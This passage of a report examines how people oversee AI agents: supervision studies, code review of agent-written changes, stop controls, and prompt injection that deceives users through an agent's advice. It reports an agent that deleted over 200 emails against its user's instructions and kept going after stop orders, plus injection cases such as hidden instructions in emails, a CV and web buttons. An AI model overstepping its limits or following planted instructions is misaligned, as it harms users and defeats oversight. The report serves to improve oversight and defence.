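To prevent this, the office manager must first follow the agent's record of steps closely enough to see the agent open the reminder. She must then notice that it has departed from its task, which requires her to know that the company has already paid invoice 2304. Next, she must judge whether the second payment is a mistake, since it would be correct if the bank had returned the first. Finally, she must intervene before the bank sends the money.

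If she manages each step nine times in ten, given that she managed the ones before it, she stops only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of such mistakes. She also has a time limit:

time to notice + time to understand + time to stop the agent < time until the effect is irreversible

An agent that permanently deletes one email every two seconds will have deleted 45 if its supervisor takes 20 seconds to notice, 30 to work out what is happening and 40 to reach a working control.

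### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why improving a machine makes it harder for the operator to understand it and to step in when it fails. In the industrial plants she wrote about, engineers automated the routine work and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that this can expand the operator's problems instead of eliminating them, and that the more advanced the control system is, "the more crucial may be the contribution of the human operator".

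The operator loses practice at the task and loses track of its current state. When the office manager entered every invoice herself, she would probably have remembered paying Northgate and recognised the reminder. After a year with the agent, she has no memory of the payment and is slower at tracing it through the bank's records. Someone hired after the agent arrived may never have learned how to trace one. Yet the cases that reach them are the unusual ones, which take the most skill.

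*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. An agent's owner, however, can usually pause it while working out what is wrong, which a plant operator often can't do with a chemical process.

### Three studies of people checking a browser agent

Developers try to make up for the lost awareness by showing people a trace, a record of the agent's plans, actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works for Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

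The first came closest to live supervision. Participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan or take over its browser, and the agent needed their approval for irreversible actions. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve price comparisons for aquarium tickets. In six of the price comparisons, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

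Some people failed because they relied on the trace. One participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website but trusted it anyway and didn't intervene.

In the second study, participants judged finished runs using different summaries. They recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was used with different tasks, so some of that gap may reflect easier tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable. A supervisor watching an agent follow a sensible plan could likewise miss a step it carried out badly.

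For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the trace and compared this new display with a copy of the existing one. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with each display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Existing display | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Average time when the person found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
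| Average confidence, from 1 to 7, when the person missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

*g* = correction × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

People who found the error did so 41 seconds faster with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the effect size was −0.67, or −0.65 after correction. The researchers counted 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, which puts this one between medium and large.

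A large effect in a study this small can be mostly luck. The intervals for accuracy and speed both include zero, so the new display might have made no difference to either, or made them worse. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. The accuracy gain amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

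The rise in misplaced confidence is plausible despite the small sample. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green tick. A participant who trusted the ticks would then feel more confident in a wrong answer. Participants had about five minutes for each run and knew that the answer might be wrong, whereas the office manager has less time and expects the agent to be right.

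### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Agents also visit websites with dark patterns, which are design features that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight.

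Tang and colleagues report that supervising an agent helped people avoid the pattern in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates show an improvement in only ten. In four tasks, everyone avoided the pattern under both conditions, and in two, supervisors did worse than people working alone. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so one or two people could reverse a small difference.

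The comparison group matters more than the count. The study compared supervised agents with people working alone, and this phase had no group in which the agent worked alone. An earlier phase did test Operator by itself. It avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Splitting the published rates along that line gives these simple averages:

| | People alone | People supervising the agent |
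|---|---:|---:|
| 11 patterns that the agent had avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 patterns at which it had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

In the first row, a supervisor who did nothing would have scored 100%, so the result is probably due mostly to the agent. The second row shows more about the people, who still gave in to the pattern nearly half the time. Someone who never looked at the screen and refused whenever Operator asked would have avoided all 16, but would have left some tasks unfinished. Participants did something similar when they ended tasks because the agent had behaved unexpectedly, for example by not scrolling through the terms and conditions. They often avoided a manipulation this way without recognising it.

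Supervisors also noticed less, reporting no dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. That difference could easily be chance, and the agent may also have steered past patterns before anyone saw them. Another possible reason, based on the interviews, is that several people looked only at what the agent had selected. One said of the other products, "I did not even see other ones."

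Eight participants said they kept switching between the agent's written plan and its browser, often missing actions as they did so, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Some also disliked the agent choosing among several good options without consulting them. This evidence that supervision is tiring and reduces control comes from interviews, not from a measured scale. The method may have added to the feeling of lost control, because participants watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause or skip, and so couldn't correct the agent.

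### What developers do instead of watching

People who use agents every day rarely supervise them this way. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

Developers set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent may never delete. They plan with the agent, dividing a large job into small pieces or writing the hardest few lines themselves to show what they want. While it works, they monitor its log or reasoning and pause it when necessary. Afterwards they review the result, which they talked about most.

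Few people monitored agents live. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at logs usually skimmed them. They relied on rough cues, such as a run taking unusually long. Redirecting an agent mid-run was also unreliable. One developer reported having to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again because it didn't get back on track even with the right information.

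Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that live monitoring was rare because these developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers, so their habits may partly reflect that company's. Developers can also discard a bad result before anyone uses it. The office manager could copy their planning and limits, but reviewing the agent's work afterward can't bring back a payment the bank has sent.

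### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to agents and extend it. They argue that someone must assess an agent's actions as it works, because nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand and a finished result doesn't reliably reveal its errors. But delegating work to agents weakens the attention, judgement and skill that this requires. If developers then train agents on the approvals of tired people, they may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

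This position paper reports no experiment of its own and shares an author, Samir Passi, with the developer interviews. Its best-supported claim is that people lose track of a running agent. The older research on complacency supports this, as do the browser studies, more weakly. The claim that people lose skill over months is based largely on evidence from other kinds of AI use, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would follow two groups of supervisors for several months, have only one group keep doing the task by hand, and then give both groups the same agent errors to catch.

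Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a possibility but don't show that it has happened. It requires developers to treat approval as a sign of good work and check it against nothing else. Anthropic's usage data also don't fit well with a simple decline in supervision, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than beginners did, though nobody knows how many of those interruptions prevented harm.

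The paper argues that better displays help but won't solve the problem, because people rarely study the details, and explanations can increase misplaced trust. Microsoft's third study, though small, also suggests this.

The slogan is somewhat misleading, however, because the damage the paper describes comes mainly from overseers no longer doing the work themselves. So its remedies include having them regularly do the task without AI, along with enforced breaks and shifts. The office manager could process one batch of invoices by hand each month to stay in practice and remember what Northgate's reminders look like.

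Many actions also do not need someone watching in real time. If the agent can only draft an email, a person can check the draft an hour later and lose nothing. The case for watching in real time is strongest when an agent can do something irreversible within seconds of deciding to.

### "Confirm before acting"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw to tidy her email. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, so she had come to trust it. When she connected her main inbox, it ignored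 her instruction and deleted more than 200 emails.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which Yue orders the agent by instant message to stop. The agent carried on, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer it was on. The press accounts all rely on her posts and differ on details such as whether the agent deleted all of the messages or archived some.

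The failure happened during compaction, according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software shortens the earlier part of a long session. Dataconomy reports that the large inbox triggered compaction, which removed Yue's safety instruction. The test inbox was probably too small to trigger it, so weeks of good behaviour there were little evidence of how the agent would behave after compaction.

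An instruction to ask first works only while the model still has the text and acts on it. The software that ran the deletions did not check whether Yue had agreed to them. An enforced limit would have been a mail account without permission to delete, or a program that held each deletion until she clicked a button. Compaction wouldn't have affected either one, because neither is stored in the conversation. Her orders to stop had the same weakness as the instruction, because they were also messages that the agent had to read and obey.

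### Parallel agents, stop controls and delays

None of these studies measured how many agents a person can supervise or how long a delay should last, so the owner has to infer rules from how supervision failed.

Participants in Microsoft's first study wanted to run several tasks at once because the agent was slow. But if the office manager divides her attention equally among three agents, then when something goes wrong with one, she will be watching a different one two times out of three. In the aquarium task, only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they weren't Washington residents, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching. The owner should therefore let at most one agent at a time take irreversible actions without approval. Any others can read and draft, but their software should make them wait before any irreversible action.

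A stop control should end the agent's process and cancel whatever it has queued, without relying on the model to cooperate. It should also cut off the agent's access to the bank and email accounts, and it has to work from the office manager's phone. The owner should test it while the agent is busy with a large job, because a control that stops an idle agent may fail when the agent is partway through 500 emails.

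Stopping the agent should also cause little disruption. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study ended the task when something looked odd, and so avoided manipulations they hadn't identified. The office manager can likewise pause the agent first and investigate afterwards, so that the investigation, which is the slowest step, doesn't have to fit within the time limit. She will do this only if a false alarm takes up just a few minutes and nobody holds it against her. The software should save the agent's progress regularly so that she can return to the last good save instead of trying to correct a confused agent with more instructions.

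Delays give a supervisor more time to step in without adding approval requests, because an action goes ahead unless she cancels it. The bank could hold the agent's payments until four o'clock, the mail system could hold routine replies for 15 minutes, and deleted files could stay for 30 days in a folder that the agent can't empty. A delay helps only if someone checks before it ends, so a 15-minute hold is no use if it starts and ends while she is at lunch. When nobody will be checking, a limit on how fast the agent can act works better. At 20 deletions an hour, an agent would need ten hours to delete 200 emails.

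With payments held until four, the office manager no longer has to watch the agent all day. She can check the list at half past three, when she isn't busy with something else. If the software shows each supplier's previous payment, taken from the bank's records, beside the new one, the second payment of invoice 2304 will appear next to the first.

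## Reviewing an agent's finished work

The half-past-three check is a short review of finished work, because the agent has already prepared the payments. The bookkeeper does a slower review each month, when she reads through the supplier list. If she accepts the forged Northgate account, and the software treats accepted accounts as familiar, later payments to it go out on her authority under the "allow" rule.

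Programmers routinely review each other's code, and researchers have measured this kind of review far better than any other. A developer or an agent submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a project's code. A reviewer reads it, comments or asks for changes, and eventually approves it. Someone then merges the changes into the project's code.

Merged code runs with the product's permissions. An attacker who gets a line of code into the program that handles customer records can copy those records to an outside address without stealing a password. This is why attackers seek a reviewer's approval, as AISI's test agent sought the open-source maintainer's. Many teams require approval from someone other than the author, so that one dishonest or careless developer can't add code alone. If the developer who instructed an agent also approves its pull request, the team loses that protection.

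### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch faults in code that appears to work. Each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, which wrote one function per task from a list of requirements. Participants could read, run and edit the code, question the agent, and run automatic checks. They handed in the work once the checks passed and they were satisfied with it. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

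The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had an obvious fault that made the checks fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. For example, one function was supposed to subtract refunds from a gym member's charges but ignored the refunds. A reviewer who only reran the supplied example might miss this, but one who entered a charge and an equal refund would notice it, because the total should be zero.

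Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They were usually confident about the others too. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In most of those 43 tasks they had also done some checking of their own:

| What happened in the 43 tasks where the defect remained | Tasks |
|---|---:|
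| The participant relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant examined a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of these tasks, the participant never produced any evidence that could have exposed the fault. Some asked the agent to check its own code, which produced a reassuring answer but no independent evidence. Participants were busy checking but had not worked out what could be wrong, so habituation and tiredness don't describe this very well.

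Knowing the subject seems to help reviewers. Participants who called themselves advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had visibly failed the checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people. The published totals also imply 14 fixes after a visible failure, while the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate rises to 18%.

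The 9% is also hard to trust because it is far below the 39% of silent defects that participants fixed when the defect came before the visible failure in the same round of three tasks. If a failure sharpened their attention for one task and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. The result makes it plausible that suspicion fades after a success, but it doesn't establish how fast.

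Feedback may be more useful. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but more of the checks in the second round concerned the actual requirements. One participant said failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect a trap. Every participant received feedback, so practice could also explain the improvement.

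The 39% isn't a catch rate for professional reviewers. The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the average depends on which defects were chosen. The participants had little at stake, and one admitted to trying less hard because of it. On the other hand, an attacker would design defects to survive a careful reading, and nobody had done that here.

### Seven months of reviews on GitHub

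Laboratory sessions are too short to show how months of reviewing affect a person. *Habituation at the Gate*, cited earlier as an example of how hard such trends are to interpret, covers 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people. Each had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal parts. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

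The approval rate for agent-written pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. In the same projects, the rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient towards everyone.

The reviewers may have grown careless about agents' code, or the code may have improved. All four main agents received updates that year, and the study didn't measure the quality of their code. The researchers favour the first explanation, habituation, because the reviewers who became most approving also cut back most on comments. They argue that someone whose trust was well founded would approve more often but inspect just as closely. This is weak evidence, because better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on.

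The comparison with human-written code also doesn't settle the question, because either explanation would affect only the agents' pull requests. The comparison across agents is inconclusive too. Among reviewers who had dealt with several agents, approval rates rose by about nine or ten percentage points for each of the three agents with enough data, but all three may have improved.

The approval rate is also easy to misread, because it is a share of all reviews and most reviews only comment. In the last tenth, 42.4% of reviews approved the change, 5.6% asked for changes and the other 52% only commented. Suppose a reviewer used to comment on each pull request twice before approving it and now comments once. Her approval rate rises from a third to a half, although she approves the same changes. The study shows that people discuss agents' code less as they gain experience with it, but not whether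 more faults get past them.

Other studies of public projects found no sharp overall drop in scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, but pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments than human ones.

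Averages like these can hide changes that nobody examined. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a person and an AI together were closed without an explicit review. Among these, changes from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. For security, these contributors' changes should get more scrutiny, because the project knows least about them.

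### A company that doubled its output

Managers can also decide that some changes don't need a human reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity within a year. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

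| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with a review by an AI program | about 19% | about 84% |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but gave about twice as many approvals without comment as before.

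The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. If all the "before" figures describe the same period, the company now merges or closes 310 pull requests in the time it used to take for 100. The number with no human review rose from 11 to 99, while the number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers were therefore doing more work, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

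He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging, so reviewers weren't simply approving agents' code without scrutiny. Late in the period, though, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which gave human reviewers no chance to catch problems in them.

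*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at 224 organisations with AI projects and found a smaller difference. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with AI use. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very productive people may account for it.

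At the company in He and colleagues' study, the drop in human review had no visible effect on quality. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers who had merged AI-written code opened more bug fixes the following week, but also more new features, by almost the same margin. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

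These measures are even less informative about security. Teams revert a change after someone notices that it did harm, but malicious code is written to go unnoticed, and it is more likely to go unnoticed when fewer people read the code.

He and colleagues first described their results as "an upper envelope" and later as an upper bound, because the company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, plenty of new code and strong encouragement from its leaders. Their main estimate of AI's effect on a given developer is also lower, at 1.46 times the earlier output. The upper bound applies only to the productivity gain, so a company with a smaller gain and fewer reviewers could still lose more human review.

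### Whether it helps to label AI-written code

The simplest remedy would be to tell reviewers that an agent wrote the code. Reviewers say this makes them stricter. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

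Those answers describe intentions, and experiments on labels have had mixed results. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), a laboratory study of 28 students, those who knew that a model had written the code were better at finding and repairing its faults. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used human-written code with added faults and labelled some of it as the work of an invented AI tool. Reviewers took longer over the labelled code but didn't scrutinise it differently. In the largest experiment, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision, and the results showed no statistically supported effect of the label.

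Labeling AI-written changes is still useful because it lets the owner find an agent's changes if the agent later turns out to have been misled. But where nearly every change is AI-written, as at the company that doubled its output, the label doesn't help a reviewer decide which ones need more attention.

### Tests the agent did not write

An agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably write a test with the same mistake, and an agent misled by an attacker might deliberately write a test that faulty code can pass. A person, or a separate system that sees only the requirements, should therefore write the important tests before looking at the code. For the gym's billing function, the requirement to subtract refunds leads directly to the test with a charge and an equal refund.

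The silent-defect experiment supports this reasoning, because participants who produced evidence capable of exposing the fault usually went on to fix it (26 of 35 tasks). But none of these studies compared reviewers who were given independent tests with reviewers who weren't. Tests also cover only what their author thought of. A test that refunds reduce the total won't reveal that the function also sends the member's card number elsewhere. To catch that, the owner needs to limit what the program can reach, or have a reviewer ask what each change does beyond its stated purpose.

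If a bookkeeper checks the supplier list against the agent's own reconciliation report instead of the signed contracts, she is relying on the agent to check its own work.

### Smaller changes

The experiment with 385 developers also found that they accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was more complex. Smaller changes therefore have some of the best experimental support of the remedies considered here, although the experiment did not test length and used single pieces of code instead of whole pull requests.

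Agents tend to write larger pull requests. At the company in the 802-developer study, the median AI-written pull request after the mandate changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for other pull requests. The owner can set a size limit and have the software send anything above it back to the agent to split up.

Dividing a task's pull requests among reviewers is risky because an attacker could spread a harmful change over several that each look harmless, and no reviewer would see the whole change. The harmful actions in Hossain and colleagues' paper similarly made sense only in light of earlier steps. One person should therefore review every part of a task and check their combined effect before the last part is merged.

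### Rotating reviewers and auditing their approvals

*Habituation at the Gate* proposes rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too large a share of an agent's work, and rechecking long runs of approvals by one person. It doesn't test either proposal.

Rotating reviewers doesn't reduce the total amount of reviewing. If five people share 500 agent-written changes a month, each still reviews 100 on average. Rotation can lower one person's exposure only by raising someone else's or by bringing in more reviewers. It may also send changes to people who know that part of the code less well, and the silent-defect experiment suggests that such knowledge matters. Rotation helps more clearly against deliberate attacks, because an attacker who has learned what one reviewer overlooks can't count on getting the same reviewer again, provided that neither the attacker nor the agent can choose the reviewer.

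A run of approvals means little unless the auditor knows how often approval is right. A reviewer who approves 93% of items, each independently, has a 23% chance of approving any given 20 in a row. A better audit would draw a random sample from everyone's approvals, add extra cases that involve passwords, payments or network access, and have a second person review them without seeing the first decision. The owner could then count the faults that the first reviewer missed.

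Software can easily record a reviewer's behaviour, such as time spent, but a long review is weak evidence of a careful one, because the reviewer may have left the window open without reading. In the silent-defect experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but part of the extra time presumably went on repairing the code. A very short review of a large change is still a reasonable ground for a second look.

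Asking reviewers how confident they are would be even less useful, because participants were confident even when they missed defects. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, out of five, for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings after the task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

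The same paper suggests showing reviewers how their approval rate changes over time, alongside the defects found later. The improvement after feedback in Dissanayake and colleagues' second round gives this some support. Showing reviewers this record would work best for faults that are found quickly, and most successful attacks aren't.

### Tools that point to consequential decisions

Software could help reviewers who don't know where to look. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a tool that looks for decisions an agent made on its own that the user would probably want to check. An ordinary program first collects evidence from the code or from the agent's record of its work. It groups evidence that belongs to one activity, such as a request, the action that followed and the agent's reply, and links related activities. A model then compares these groups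 with the user's requirements and lists the decisions to verify, with references to the original evidence.

One of their tests resembles the silent-defect experiment. They made 500 alterations to the code of 100 projects. Each alteration broke a documented behaviour, but the project's existing tests still passed. In one example, a program that was supposed to accept only exact matches also accepted answers with a similar meaning. All eight models they tried located the altered code better with the tool than without it.

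A second test used 100 real sessions in which a user had later objected to something the agent did. The models saw only what came before the objection. They identified at least one piece of evidence on the reference list in 37% to 61% of sessions with the tool, depending on the model, and in 34% to 55% without it. Even the best model using the tool found none of the listed evidence in about four sessions out of ten, so a reviewer who looked only where the tool pointed would have missed that evidence too.

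Sun and colleagues also connected the tool to Codex and tried it on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, a check of an outside service had passed only because the program reused a stored reply instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only when it used the tool. The tasks are illustrations, and the study didn't measure whether the tool helped people review work better.

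That experiment would be worth running because the possible benefit is large. In the 34 tasks where Dissanayake and colleagues' participants never produced evidence of the defect, a note such as "the code ignores refunds; requirement 3 says to subtract them" might have been enough. It would have helped less in the nine where they already had the evidence or had recognised the fault. The experiment should also include changes for which the tool produces no note, to test whether reviewers then stop checking the code themselves.

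## When an attacker reaches the user through the agent

Agents also give advice, which users may act on themselves. Suppose the owner no longer lets the agent change suppliers' bank details, and only the office manager can do so, in the bank's app. A forged email says that Northgate has changed banks and includes an altered invoice. The agent summarises the morning's mail and recommends updating Northgate's account before paying invoice 2291. The office manager enters the new account number and sends £4,180 to the attacker.

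The agent read the attacker's text, which shaped its summary, and the office manager received that summary as advice from a tool she relies on. She then acted with authority that neither the attacker nor the agent had. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this agent-mediated deception and contrasts it with phishing, where the victim receives an unexpected message and has some reason to be suspicious. Someone who has delegated a task to an agent mostly wants to know whether it is done.

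### Why limits on the agent don't stop this

Sandboxes, standing rules and automated reviewers control an agent's tool calls, but in this attack the agent makes no forbidden call. It reads an email and writes a summary, which is its job, and the office manager takes the harmful action. The rewritten approval request, which requires a phone call, never appears because the software creates one only when the agent itself tries to pay.

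Taking away more of the agent's tools wouldn't help much either. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, a hidden note in a CV changes how an agent ranks job candidates. The agent doesn't need the power to hire anyone, because the attack succeeds if a manager accepts the ranking.

Some technical rules depend on a person. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent only two of these unless a person is in the loop. The company's agent has all three, so the office manager must approve what it does. This limits what a misled agent can do alone, but the attacker can also mislead the manager.

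Some other injection attacks are easier to defend against. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money* cites a flaw, reported in July 2026, in which a hidden comment in a code review request could hijack Microsoft's Azure DevOps agent, which then acted with the reviewer's access. A developer can reduce that risk by giving the agent less access than the reviewer has. A business owner has less room to cut the office manager's access, because someone has to be able to change bank details.

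### OWASP's category for misplaced trust

OWASP, an open-source security community, lists this kind of attack as ASI09, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", in its 2026 top ten risks for agents. According to the security vendor Zealynx, it is the only one of the ten in which the target is the user's reasoning rather than the agent's code or context.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09* gives four common patterns:

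- reasoning that users can't question
- sensitive actions without a confirmation step
- emotional manipulation
- "fake explainability", meaning reasons that the agent has made up

Zealynx sorts the attacks by the human weakness they exploit. People extend social trust to software that seems personable, defer to software that seems authoritative, and tire of confirming things.

Giving users reasons they can question and adding confirmation steps might counter the first two patterns, but neither helps if the confirmation only repeats what the agent claimed. Zealynx makes the same objection to human approval in general, because the person can approve the wrong thing.

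PointGuard AI also notes that the user performs the "final, audited action", so an investigator may never learn that the agent was involved. The owner can fix this fairly easily by having the software store the agent's advice, and the emails it was based on, with the record of what the office manager did.

It is much less clear how often such attacks happen. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, so it reflects expert judgement rather than a count of incidents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write in the announcement that the ten risks "are not theoretical", and they give example incidents for six of them, but not for ASI09. Help Net Security reports that a later OWASP review links published vulnerabilities and breaches to "nearly every" category, which may or may not include ASI09.

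Some of the cases that people connect with ASI09 fit it badly because the agent is deceived, not a person. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) describes a training workshop example in which an agent approves a $50,000 invoice because of a claim in its description that an executive has already agreed. A proposed entry for OWASP's incident tracker on GitHub assigns ASI09 to a 2024 game in which a player talked a cryptocurrency agent into releasing about $47,000.

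Businesses already try to influence people through their AI assistants. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. When someone clicks the button, the hidden text instructs their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies sought favourable recommendations rather than stolen money, and the count doesn't measure how many users followed biased advice.

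The scarcity of known thefts is weak evidence that they don't happen. A company that loses money this way will find the office manager's name on the payment, so it may record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

### 303 people with compromised agents

Li and colleagues recruited 303 people online and gave each person three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, planning a trip or producing a medical report. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. The trip-planning agent, for example, inflated a competitor's price to favour one seller. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted "unsure" as noticing.

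Each participant saw one of three warnings:

| Warning | Attacks noticed | By people with IT or coding expertise | By others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Notice shown once, at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Alert that interrupts when output is suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Few people understood what had happened. With the opening notice, the share who correctly described the attack was 2.7%.

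The paper presents the 8.6% as a share of participants, but elsewhere it reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed an attack. The figures fit together if the 8.6% is a share of tasks, since each participant did three.

The inconsistency in the group sizes is more serious. The text describes random assignment to three groups of about 100, but the tables give 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw. The gap between the notice and the other two warnings is still large, but the gap between the reminder and the alert could easily be due to chance.

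The alert helped most with cover letters and web searches. The share of people who noticed rose from 6.3% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% when it searched the web, but only from 7.9% to 15% for trip planning and from 9.3% to 15% for email. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of checking, because anyone can look over a letter, but a travel price has to be compared with something. These task-level figures are rough because only about 20 of the 60 people in the alert group did each task, so 15% is about three people.

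Some participants may have had little to notice, because the compromised email agent sent out private information and then deleted the evidence. The low rate for that task therefore doesn't show that people were careless. The main results also include no group with an uncompromised agent, so some participants who answered "unsure" might have given the same answer without an attack.

Most importantly, the study measured whether people noticed the attack, not whether they followed the advice. Someone can notice something odd and go ahead anyway, or miss the attack and happen to choose a different candidate. People probably follow most advice they don't question, as research on automation bias would predict, but the 8.6% figure still doesn't measure how many attacks they would stop.

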